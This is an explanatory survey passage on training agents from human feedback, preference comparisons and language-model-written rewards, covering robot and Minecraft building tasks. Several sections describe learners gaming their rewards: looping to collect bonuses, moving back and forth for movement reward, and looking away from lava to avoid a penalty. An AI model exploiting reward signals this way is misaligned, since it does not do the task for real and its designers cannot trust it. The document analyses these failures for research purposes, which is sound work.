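r = rₑ + λₐrₐ + λₛrₛ

where rₑ is the task reward. The action bonus rₐ is 1 if the learner took the predicted best action and the confidence is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus rₛ works in the same way for arriving in a state predicted to be good. Xiao and colleagues set the weights λₐ and λₛ to 0.2 and 0.1.

FRESH was tested on two Atari games with delayed rewards. In *Bowling*, the points for knocking down every pin arrive only after the next turn, and in *Skiing*, the score for passing through gates arrives at the end. Trainers gave 500 judgements for *Bowling* and 5,000 for *Skiing* before the learner began, then added more during training. Over five runs, FRESH averaged 187 in *Bowling*, 21.4% above a human expert, while a standard deep learning algorithm without feedback scored 70.5. In *Skiing*, FRESH matched the expert's score of −4,400.

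Deep TAMER had already reached about 180 in *Bowling* without using the task reward, so that game provides little evidence that combining the two signals helps. *Skiing* provides more, because FRESH did better there than a policy that followed only the feedback network.

Using several outputs helped. With only one each for actions and states, the learner's average score in *Bowling* fell below the expert's, and its results varied more. The threshold had less effect than expected from the design, since the best setting accepted about 97% of action predictions and 85% of state predictions. A stricter setting that rejected about 15% of action predictions gave worse results. The confidence formula for actions is odd because it takes the standard deviation of arbitrary action numbers, so two outputs that choose actions 1 and 4 count as further apart than two that choose 1 and 2.

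FRESH doesn't remove the danger of reward loops. Xiao and colleagues found that early in training the learner could get stuck while collecting bonuses, so they subtracted a penalty whenever the game image barely changed. This wouldn't stop a robot from placing and removing the same block, because the image changes every time. Xiao and colleagues also kept the bonus weights constant, so a loop that earned bonuses early in training could keep earning them. They suggest turning the network's predictions into a potential, which in principle would fix the loop problem.

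### Continuous ratings and a substitute trainer

Key presses reduce an opinion to good or bad, and the trainer has to stop watching for a moment to choose a key. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, replaced the keys with a window in which the position of the mouse gives a continuous rating. The program reads a rating at every step and adds it to the task reward:

rₜ = rₜ(human) + rₜ(task)

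It allows for the trainer's reaction time by shifting every rating back two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games. DDPG, an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm, then learns from the sum.

While the trainer is rating, a second neural network learns to predict the ratings from what the learner sees and does. The trainer stops after ten minutes, and the network supplies the ratings for the remaining ten minutes of training.

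Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games. The learner had to find a treasure in one maze and catch an opponent in the other. It saw only the parts of the maze it had explored, received 10 points for success and lost 1 point per step. The researchers compared GUIDE with DDPG alone, another standard algorithm and a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions.

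In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than with DDPG alone, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. After two minutes of feedback, learners guided by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests were exploring more of the treasure maze than learners without a trainer. By the end, both groups explored about equally fast. This suggests that the ratings helped mainly by getting the learner to search sooner, which a learner with a sparse reward needs to do.

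Those 15 people also trained more successful learners than the group as a whole. The best predictors were two tests of spatial reasoning, which asked people to rotate shapes in their heads and work out which pieces fit together. Such skills would plausibly matter at least as much for judging blocks in an arch, though the study didn't include construction.

The substitute trainer works best if the person's ratings depend only on the situation and the action, but the virtual-dog experiment showed that people's standards also depend on the learner's history. A network trained on the first ten minutes of ratings may therefore keep giving high ratings to beginner's work after the learner has improved. Zhang and colleagues checked the network by inspecting its predictions on unseen attempts, which doesn't show how much it contributed during the second ten minutes.

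A program could reduce the effect of a trainer's changing standards by keeping only the order of ratings that the trainer gave close together in time. If one stretch of behaviour received 0.6 and another received 0.2 a few seconds later, the program would record that the first was better and discard the numbers. It could then fit a reward model to these comparisons.

The mazes also limit reward loops. Each step subtracts 1 point, so wasting a step raises the total only if the trainer rates it above 1, and every attempt ends after 15 seconds. A reward for a standing tower has no such penalty per step.

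### Judging a skill before the robot moves

A trainer's job is also easier when a task involves fewer decisions. A robot that chooses small arm movements may need hundreds of them to stack two blocks, and most are hard to judge individually. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) introduced SEED, a method in which the robot chooses among ready-made skills such as picking up, placing or pushing an object. One part of the policy selects the skill, and another chooses details such as the position.

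Each skill takes about 100 low-level steps. If placing a block takes one "pick" and one "place", a ten-block tower needs 20 decisions instead of about 2,000. The trainer then has 20 decisions to judge, each with an obvious purpose.

People can also judge a skill before the robot carries it out. The program displays a picture of the workspace marked with the proposed skill and position, and the trainer presses a key for good or bad. Early in training, the robot doesn't move. It starts to carry out its choices only when the trainer is confident in them, so bad early proposals don't knock over a tower.

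Like TAMER, SEED learns from the trainer's judgements instead of the task reward. It adds a small penalty for choosing a position far from any relevant object. Because most early proposals are bad, SEED trains on equal numbers of good and bad examples once it has some good ones.

The researchers tested SEED on five tasks. In the two simulated tasks, the robot had to move its gripper to a target area and stack a small block on a larger one. In the other three, a real robot arm had to sweep a toy into a dustpan with a broom, put a toy in a drawer and close it, and cook a hot dog. To cook the hot dog, it had to put a pan on a stove, put a sausage in the pan and then move the sausage to a bun.

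In the stacking task, SEED learned within 800,000 steps and clearly beat the four comparison methods. One of these, MAPLE-aff, uses the same kind of skills with a hand-written bonus for applying them in sensible places, and its developers had reported that it needed about four million steps to learn stacking. However, the feedback in simulation came from formulas instead of people, so this result shows what SEED can do with an ideal trainer.

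On the real robot, people gave the feedback, and one person trained each task twice. SEED learned all three tasks, while TAMER, which required trainers to judge low-level movements, never succeeded with the same amount of feedback. The second training session went much better than the first, apparently because the trainers had learned how to give useful feedback. The researchers tried MAPLE-aff only on the first part of the hot dog task, picking up the pan. It succeeded once in 250 decisions, compared with an average of nine times for SEED.

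They also counted safety violations, meaning incidents that made someone press the emergency stop or reset the scene by hand:

| Task | TAMER | MAPLE-aff | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 0.25% | 8.50% | 1.11% |
| Putting away a toy | 0.26% | 1.19% | 0.40% |
| Cooking a hot dog | 0.49% | 3.54% | 0.51% |

The percentages are per decision, and each TAMER decision covers only one low-level step, so they make TAMER look safer than it was. A skill lasts about 100 steps, so TAMER's rate in the sweeping task comes to roughly one violation in the time it takes to run four skills.

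Skills make a long task shorter, but someone has to program them first, and they must work reliably. A picture of a proposed placement also can't show whether the structure will hold. A trainer can probably judge a tower of cubes by looking, but may approve a mistake in an arch that will fall three blocks later. Without a task reward, SEED has no other signal to correct that mistake.

### Fading the trainer's influence

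When a program combines both signals, the weight on the trainer's signal should normally shrink as the learner improves, because the signal is most helpful early on and its errors late in training limit the final result. The simplest schedule reduces the weight after every attempt, as in the 2010 experiments. This suits a trainer who has already left, but the weight would soon be too small for feedback from a trainer who wanted to step in later to have much effect.

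In 2012, Knox and Stone therefore let the weight depend on how recently the trainer had given feedback in similar situations. The program keeps a list, e, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature of the state and action. During training, the numbers for the active features rise, and at all other times every number shrinks. The weight in the current situation is

β = c(e · f) / ‖f‖₁

where f lists the current features, ‖f‖₁ is their sum and c is the maximum weight. If the current features closely match recently trained ones, the fraction might be 0.9, and in an unfamiliar part of the task it might be 0.05. A trainer could use this to correct how a robot places the last block of an arch without regaining much influence over the foundations, which the robot already builds well.

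One of the researchers trained learners in Mountain Car and Cart Pole, beginning either at the start or after the learners had practised alone for 20 to 25 attempts. Every combination did better than learning without a trainer, and in Cart Pole even the weakest earned almost twice the reward. Training from the start gave the highest total reward. But when only the reward earned after the trainer began is counted, learners that had practised alone first did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. The researcher did only three runs of each kind, so these differences are tentative.

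*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent comparison of fading, though in trip planning rather than building. The researchers trained language models to search for flights, hotels and restaurants and then write an itinerary. The rewards came from automatic checks of the finished plan instead of human feedback. Like a tower, a plan can be mostly right and still fail, because it must pass every common-sense rule, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and meet all the user's requirements, such as a budget.

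The dense reward gave partial credit for each rule that a plan satisfied. The semi-sparse reward gave credit only for satisfying a whole group of rules, and the sparse reward only for complete success. A staged reward started with the dense version for two passes through the training data, switched to the semi-sparse version for two more, and finished with one pass on success alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests that each model completed successfully, by its number of parameters:

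| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward did best with the two smaller models and worst with the largest. Wu and colleagues think that small models need the gradual guidance, while a larger one can use the detailed reward throughout. The evidence about small models is thin, because the staged reward led by only 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 requests. It trailed by 5.8 points with the largest model, which is less likely to be chance. The stages also changed at fixed times, regardless of what the model had learned, so a schedule based on success rates might have given different results.

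The sparse reward did surprisingly well, probably because success was never very rare. The models had first trained on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model, and the training algorithm compared eight attempts at each request. If every attempt had a 6.9% chance of success, about 44% of these groups would contain at least one success. A learner that guesses the placement of ten blocks succeeds once in 60 million attempts, so it would depend much more on the early stages of a shaped reward. Even in travel planning, the staged reward wasn't enough when the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on hard requests. It succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% when it trained on a mixture of easy and hard requests.

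Dense rewards also hurt performance on other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of factual questions that required searching Wikipedia. The largest model planned travel best after training with the dense reward, but that training also gave it its lowest average on these questions, 36.7%. It averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning and 42.9% after training with the semi-sparse reward.

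## Rewards learned from comparisons between attempts

A trainer who rates a robot's work needs a consistent scale, but people tend to change theirs as the robot improves. Choosing the better of two attempts is often easier, and a program can fit a reward model to many such choices. Nobody then has to write a formula for what makes a good bridge or give feedback after every block.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

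- The learner practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
- The program takes pairs of short clips from these attempts and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.
- The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

As the learner improves, the person sees clips of its new behaviour, so the reward model keeps getting judgements about what the learner currently does.

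### The Bradley–Terry formula

The reward model predicts a reward for every step. To predict which of two clips a person will prefer, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip to get the totals R₁ and R₂. It then applies a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the totals are 3 and 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Only the difference matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

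The program fits the model by penalizing wrong or uncertain predictions. The penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With totals of 3 and 2, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person couldn't compare.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. Without it, a single mistake on an easy pair could distort the model badly.

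Comparisons can't determine every part of a reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero and removed every rule that ended an attempt because of something the learner did. In a building task, attempts do end, so a constant bonus for every step can discourage the learner from finishing, as generous praise can.

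### From a verdict on an attempt to a reward for a step

A person who prefers one attempt to another doesn't explain which placement made the difference. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons, by finding steps that are common in preferred attempts and rare in rejected ones.

Suppose a structure needs three blocks, and the reward model is a table with one number for each placement, all initially zero. In attempt A, the learner places the first two blocks correctly and the third incorrectly. In attempt B, it places only the first block correctly. The person prefers A.

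Both totals were zero, so the model had predicted 50%. With a learning rate of 1, the correction adds 0.5 to every step in A and subtracts 0.5 from every step in B. The first placement is the same in both attempts, so its two changes cancel. The correct second block now has a reward of 0.5, but so does the wrong third block, because both were part of the better attempt.

The person then compares A with attempt C, in which all three blocks are right. The model's total reward is 1 for A and 0.5 for C, so it predicts a 38% chance that the person will prefer C. The person does prefer C, so the correction is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The first two placements are the same in both attempts, so their rewards don't change. The reward for the correct third block rises from 0 to 0.62, and the reward for the wrong one drops from 0.5 to −0.12.

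After two verdicts, the learner gets a reward as soon as it places the second block. The reward for the first block is still zero, because nobody has yet compared an attempt that got that block right with one that got it wrong.

This kind of credit assignment could help with delayed collapse. If a badly placed fourth block brings an arch down when the learner adds the seventh, an unfavorable judgment of the whole attempt lowers the reward for both placements. Later comparisons can restore the reward for the seventh, because similar placements also occur in arches that stand. TAMER applies feedback only to the last few moments before a key press, so it would mostly lower the reward for the seventh placement.

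However, each verdict provides at most one bit of information to divide among all the placements in two attempts. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, notes that feedback can become very sparse when people judge whole sequences instead of single steps. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds as a compromise. Longer clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

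### Results in games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and asked them to compare clips. Each comparison typically took 3 to 5 seconds. The learner never received the real reward, which the researchers used only to measure its performance.

On eight simulated robot tasks, learners trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward, learners did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward any behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later, which amounts to shaping.

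Human judgement sometimes provided better shaping than the simulated judge. Contractors comparing clips of Ant, a four-legged robot, were asked to prefer those in which it stood upright. The robot learned more from their comparisons than from the simulated judge's, although the real reward also included a bonus for staying upright.

The racing game *Enduro* is a closer parallel to a building task. Its score depends on overtaking other cars, which rarely happens through random driving. The simulated judge was little help because it could only compare scores. People, however, preferred clips in which the car got closer to overtaking. With 5,500 of their comparisons, the learner beat one standard algorithm trained on the score and matched another.

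Comparisons can therefore help with a sparse reward if the judge sees useful differences between failed attempts. A judge who only checks whether a tower stands would call nearly every early pair of attempts a tie. In *Q\*bert*, the learner trained on people's comparisons did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each of these results with human judges comes from a single run.

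The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the model captured just part of the real reward. In *Pong*, some learners avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies were very long. In the block example, the early attempts used to fit the model may not include a learner removing and replacing the same block. If the learner discovers this loop later, someone has to see it and prefer a different attempt.

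### Learning the weights for a bridge

El Amrani used this method to learn the weights of Vallat's six bridge features in a semester project at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The bridges had to span gaps one to seven triangles wide. Friction between the hexagonal blocks was high, roughly as if mortar held them together.

An attempt takes only a few seconds to watch, so the judge compared whole attempts instead of clips. In each of the 20 training rounds, the policy practised for 1,000 attempts with the current reward, the judge compared pairs of attempts, and the program refitted the weights. The judge made 400 comparisons in total, but the program stored only the latest 100. El Amrani then trained new policies with the finished rewards and compared them with a policy trained on Vallat's hand-set reward.

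In most tests, the judge was a program that picked the attempt with more reward under Vallat's formula, so El Amrani could check whether the method recovered the formula's weights. In another test, a person made the comparisons, but technical problems stopped it after 11 rounds.

The table shows the weights after El Amrani shifted each set to make its average zero:

| Feature | Hand-set | Random start | Learned from simulated judge | Learned from a person, 11 rounds |
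|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.46 | 0.51 | 3.44 | 3.07 |
| Failure | −2.54 | −1.37 | −2.80 | −3.78 |
| Closer | −0.14 | 3.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Sides | −0.49 | 1.22 | −0.18 | −1.25 |
| Opposing sides | −0.54 | −1.01 | −0.36 | 0.78 |
| Action | −0.74 | −2.80 | −0.84 | 0.41 |

The shift subtracts 0.54 from each of Vallat's weights, which turns the bonus of 0.4 for narrowing the gap into −0.14. Attempts differ in length, so subtracting 0.54 from the action weight makes long bridges less attractive relative to short ones.

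With the simulated judge, the learned weights came fairly close to the hand-set ones. The weight for success took the longest to rise, and only began to around the tenth round, because few early attempts succeeded and so few comparisons included a success. Sparse success was still a problem, although the policy could learn from the other features in the meantime. Some weights were still changing when training ended.

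El Amrani tested each finished policy by making it take the action it rated highest at every step. The table gives the average over all seven gap widths, with the return measured by Vallat's reward:

| Reward used for training | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | 6.03 | 100% |
| Weights learned from simulated judge | 6.17 | 100% |
| The same, with selected pairs | 6.05 | 100% |
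| Neural network learned from simulated judge | −1.32 | 0% |
| Weights learned from a person | 5.00 | 100% |

For the "selected pairs", the program used three reward models and chose the pairs of attempts on which their predictions differed most. This should make each comparison more informative, but it had no clear benefit here. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, a similar method worsened performance on some tasks.

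Despite the perfect success rates, the rewards led to different results under the partly random policy that soft actor-critic uses during training. Learners with the hand-set reward completed about 90% of bridges across gaps of six and seven, compared with about 60% for learners with the reward from the simulated judge. A policy can give the right action the highest probability at every step and still choose bad actions too often.

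El Amrani suspects that the bonus for narrowing the gap was too large. It was about a fifth of the success reward, compared with 8% in Vallat's original weights. The bonus seemed to help early in training but hurt later. One finished bridge had a useless block on top, which the robots probably placed because it brought one side closer to the other.

The learned weights only partly support this explanation. Placing a block that narrows the gap and touches the structure on one face earns 0.74 for getting closer, but loses 0.84 for the action and 0.18 for the touching face, a net loss of 0.28 before counting the delay to the success reward. The bonus reduces the penalty for a useless block but doesn't outweigh it. That could still matter under a partly random policy, which makes mistakes with small penalties more often than mistakes with large ones.

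### A person judges the bridges

The person's comparisons produced weights much like Vallat's for success and failure, with an even larger penalty for failure. The main differences were small bonuses for taking actions and touching opposite sides, both of which the hand-set reward penalizes once its weights are shifted.

These bonuses probably came from the early rounds, when most attempts failed at the first or second block. The person tended to prefer more elaborate failures, even when several of the blocks made no sense. Both weights were falling when the trial stopped, so more rounds might have corrected them.

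The person may have been consistent, since someone can prefer a five-block failure to a one-block failure and still prefer a short successful bridge to a long one. But the linear model has only one weight for actions, which applies to both successes and failures. If most comparisons are between failures, the model can learn that more blocks are better and apply this to bridges that are nearly finished. Storing only the latest 100 comparisons lets the weights recover, but the model loses what it learned from earlier comparisons, which may still be correct.

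The final policy reflected this early preference for complexity. It did worse on narrow gaps, where extra blocks get in the way. On the widest gaps, it did slightly better than the policies trained with the simulated judge, but worse than the one trained with Vallat's reward.

The method was also slow. With randomly chosen pairs, a full run took 2 days and 13 hours. Selecting pairs by disagreement added a day, and the neural-network model took 5 days and 8 hours. Training paused after every round until the judge had answered, so a person might have to stay available for days. El Amrani suggests letting people answer on a smartphone. Another option is to have a vision-language model make some of the comparisons. *Preference VLM* (2025) found that this could halve the number of human comparisons on five simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer.

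The neural network is the most interesting failure, because it tested whether comparisons could replace the hand-written features as well as their weights. El Amrani thinks it needed longer training, and it probably also needed more comparisons. A network of that design has on the order of 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the program fitted it to at most 100 stored comparisons at a time. The linear model had only six numbers to fit, and the simulated judge used the same six features, so a good fit was possible from the start.

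This student project used a single graphics card, and most tests ran only once. El Amrani warns readers to treat the results and explanations with caution. The differences between returns of 6.03, 6.05 and 6.17 could easily be due to chance. The hand-set reward already solved every gap, so the study couldn't show whether comparisons help where hand-tuning fails. It does suggest that a few hundred comparisons can replace much of the tuning once someone has chosen good features.

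### Building village houses in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) contests tested ways of learning from people in 2021 and 2022. The tasks included finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a house that suits its village. Nobody has a short list of features that make a house suit its village.

In the house task, a program starts in or near a village with building materials. It has 12 minutes to build a new house in the local style, in a sensible place and without harming the village. It must then turn around slowly to show the result. Its only input is the images on the screen. People watched videos of two programs and chose the one that did better. The organizers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for games, and set the average for each task to about zero.

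The 2021 contest produced little progress on building houses. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that all the entries had similar house scores, between −0.12 and 0.18.

One team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons but ran out of time to collect them from people, so it generated them with automatic rules. The rules ranked clips of a human player above clips of the learner, clips of the learner above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the learner with it brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out of its entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained little information about the task. A model could satisfy most of these rules by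 recognizing skilful movement, without learning anything about roofs or walls.

The winning team, KAIROS, didn't use reinforcement learning. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) explain in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* that it wasn't feasible because there was no reward signal and only four days of computing for all the tasks. Their program learned to walk around by imitating human players and to recognize places such as open ground from 81,888 labelled images. A fixed script then built the house.

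In the team's own comparison, seven people made 268 judgements across the four tasks. On houses, the program with learned movement scored 23.81, a version with scripted movement 25.81, pure imitation 19.83, and human players 39.05. Each score had an uncertainty of about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the two scripted builders, one with learned movement and one with scripted movement, were hard to tell apart, but both scored well below people.

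### The 2022 contest

The organizers of the 2022 contest wanted more teams to learn from human feedback. They supplied VPT, a large network that had learned to play Minecraft from over 70,000 hours of online video, so entrants didn't have to teach a program to walk. They also provided recordings of people doing the tasks. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these house scores:

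| Entry | Method | House score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | Human play | 2.34 and 2.28 |
| GoUp | Scripted building with learned movement and recognition | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.04 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model from comparisons | −0.31 |
| KAIROS | Imitation combined with a reward model from comparisons | −0.36 |
| Organizers' baseline | Imitation only | −0.42 |
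| Random actions | None | −1.16 |

GoUp, the overall winner, used VPT to explore and an image classifier to find flat ground. It then built the pillars, walls and doors with fixed sequences of actions. It used the screen image to detect which stage it had reached and to align itself.

KAIROS entered again but replaced its winning scripts with a new algorithm that combined imitation of human players with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. KABasalt planned to train first on recordings and then with a reward model. Both teams won research prizes, although they scored only slightly above the imitation baseline on the house-building task and slightly below it on average across the four tasks.

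These scores are evidence that scripts were the better choice under the contest's rules, but much weaker evidence about preference learning. The leads of 0.06 and 0.11 over the baseline are small, and the judges called 44% of all house comparisons a draw. The contest also compared complete systems, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the reward model in either team's entry. KABasalt put much of its effort into making incompatible software work together.

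The contest's limits on computing time and feedback were severe for a task this long. For the final check, the organizers retrained each leading entry on a single graphics card, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. In *BEDD*, a dataset drawn from the contest (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), judges took an average of 375 seconds to compare two house videos, answer several questions and write an explanation. At that rate, ten hours would allow 96 comparisons even if all the feedback went to the house task, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for each Atari game.

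Shorter clips would allow more comparisons, but each would show very little of a house. In the human recordings, a player took about six and a half minutes and pressed the block-placing button about 180 times, or roughly once every 2.2 seconds. A two-second clip would show about one block being placed. A judge might see that the player had placed it neatly, but not whether the house had a roof or matched its neighbours.

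VPT itself may also have limited the teams' results. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that VPT's short observation window made long plans, such as building a house, difficult. The network's memory holds the last 128 frames, about six seconds of play. A better reward can't easily make up for a policy whose memory no longer includes the walls it has already built.

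A reward model could get more from each comparison by learning from the judges' answer to each question separately. For houses, the questions covered which player had chosen the better location, used more suitable blocks, avoided unnecessary ones and matched the village's style. Developers could then reward a program for building a solid house but penalize it for using the wrong material, instead of fitting one number to an overall verdict.

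### Later results in Minecraft

After the two contests, Milani and colleagues reported in *BEDD* that no program had yet matched human players' overall performance. Several later Minecraft studies used tasks that are easier to check.

Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, developed UniTeam's method further. Their program copies recorded actions and doesn't learn from comparisons. They restated UniTeam's 2022 house score but ran new measurements only for finding caves, because that was the only task they could reliably test automatically. Their program found a cave in 43% of attempts, compared with 24% to 33% for versions of VPT trained by imitation.

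*DIP-RL* (2023) inferred comparisons from human recordings instead of asking people to compare attempts. On a tree-chopping task, its learner matched the largest number of logs collected in any human attempt. Counting logs is far simpler than judging a house, so this result is little evidence of how well the method would judge a building's style or stability.

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, had more success by using comparisons to adjust only a policy's goal, the list of numbers it receives as its instruction. They start with a policy that can already follow instructions in Minecraft and leave it unchanged. The program makes about 100 attempts, picks out the best and the worst, and changes the goal to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. It doesn't need a separate reward model.

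Over 17 tasks, this improved the performance of two existing policies by an average of 72.0% and 81.6%. A small set of comparisons is enough because they adjust only a short list of numbers, much as 400 comparisons were enough for six bridge weights.

The tasks included collecting wood and making a crafting table, and the game's own rewards often replaced human judges. Zhao and colleagues also left out tasks on which the original policy never succeeded. Their method selects among things a policy can already do, so it would have little to select from if none of the 100 attempts produced anything like a house.

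## Progress rewards from language and vision models

Human judgement is too slow for many long building tasks. Even with ready-made skills like those in SEED, a ten-block tower takes 20 decisions. A trainer who spent five seconds on each would need about 28 hours to judge 1,000 attempts. Pretrained models can make these judgements cheaply and at any hour, and their training data cover many everyday objects and tasks.

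Researchers use language and vision models to provide rewards in three ways. A language model can write the reward as a program, which then runs at every step without the model. It can also compare pairs of attempts in place of a human judge, so that developers can train a reward model on its answers. A vision model can estimate from video of the robot how much of the task is complete.

### Reward code for Minecraft

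Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Auto MC-Reward*, used GPT-4 to write and revise rewards for Minecraft tasks. Their system repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the game and the available measurements, such as the distance to each visible type of block, the player's health and its past positions. It writes the reward as a Python function, with comments explaining the design.
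2. A second prompt has GPT-4 check the code for errors and for mismatches with the comments, with up to three rounds of corrections.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with this reward.
4. GPT-4 analyses the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests changes for the next version.

GPT-4 sets only the sign of each reward. One part of the reward function returns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a disaster such as death, and 0 otherwise. The other part returns 0.1, −0.1 or 0 for intermediate behaviour, and the program adds the two. This avoids tuning weights, but the intermediate rewards can still outweigh the goal. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, a reward of 0.1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 10, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.1 on the step when it happens.

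The first version of the reward code for the diamond search rewarded movement, so the learner went back and forth to collect the reward. GPT-4 changed the code to favour places the learner hadn't visited. The learner still often died in lava, so the next version penalized having lava in view. The learner then looked up or down to keep the lava out of sight, which also stopped it from exploring. A further revision restricted the viewing angle, and the learner turned away from lava and kept searching.

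The table gives success rates in percent. MineCLIP, one of the comparison methods, rewards game images that match a written description of the task.

| Training | Find diamond ore | Reach a tree | Reach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Reward for success only | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

All the reinforcement learners started from policies trained to imitate another program's play, using about 153 hours of recordings. With no checking or revision, GPT-4's first draft of the diamond reward gave a success rate of 35.1%, no better than imitation alone. Checking the code raised the rate to 40.5%, and analysing failures brought it to 45.2%. Without the check, the code could make errors such as penalizing "magma" when the game's name for it is "lava".

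People still had to describe the task and choose the measurements. The tasks were searches rather than building tasks, and each had a clear test for success, which the village house lacks. Analysing only the last 32 steps could miss the cause of a delayed collapse.

### Staged rewards from a person's requests

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, keeps a person involved but needs only a short request in everyday language. The person watches a video of a simulated robot arm and asks for a change, such as putting the red cube instead of the purple one at the bottom of a stack.

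GPT-4o first identifies what the request refers to, using images, object positions and earlier requests. It then divides the new task into stages, such as picking up the green cube and placing it on the red one. A second language model, o1-mini, turns the stages into reward code and checks it for common mistakes. Its instructions explain how to withhold the reward for a later stage until the robot reaches it, which is useful when blocks must be placed in a particular order. The system trains policies with up to three versions of the reward from each round of code writing, and the person picks the best one from videos.

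Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 requests in five simulated settings, including stacking cubes and putting objects in bins or a drawer. The policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and people were more satisfied after 86% of the requests. For the 36 requests in the longer tasks, the success rate was 82%.

Satisfaction is a more useful measure than the success rate, which only measures whether the robot achieved the goal in the generated code. That goal may not be what the person wanted. When the researchers removed the step that interprets requests, the system often left the old reward nearly unchanged, so the robot could succeed at the old task while ignoring the request.

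By that measure, ROSETTA did 33% better than Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems that write reward code. Each system had only one round to respond to a request, although the earlier two were designed to improve results on a fixed task over several rounds. ROSETTA did not beat them on requests to correct a robot's existing behaviour, the kind of feedback they were built for.

Mistakes in the code can also carry over from one request to the next. In one sequence, the code set the target for picking up an apple 10 cm too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The next reward kept the error, and this time the robot never succeeded.

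ROSETTA requires much less human attention than judging every action does, but someone still has to watch the videos, make requests and choose between policies. It also needs the simulator's code. The researchers asked people to avoid requests that depended on the robot's earlier actions, because the reward functions had almost no access to that history.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare attempts, as people did for Christiano and colleagues. *LAPP*, a 2025 system by Jian, Wei and colleagues, gives GPT-4o mini a description of the desired behaviour and numerical records of pairs of attempts, with five pairs in each query. The records contain measurements such as speed, body angle and whether each foot is touching the ground. For each pair, the model has the same choices as the human judges had.

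The program fits a reward model to its answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula or a version that accounts for recent history. It then adds the model's prediction to a hand-designed reward, usually with a weight of 1.

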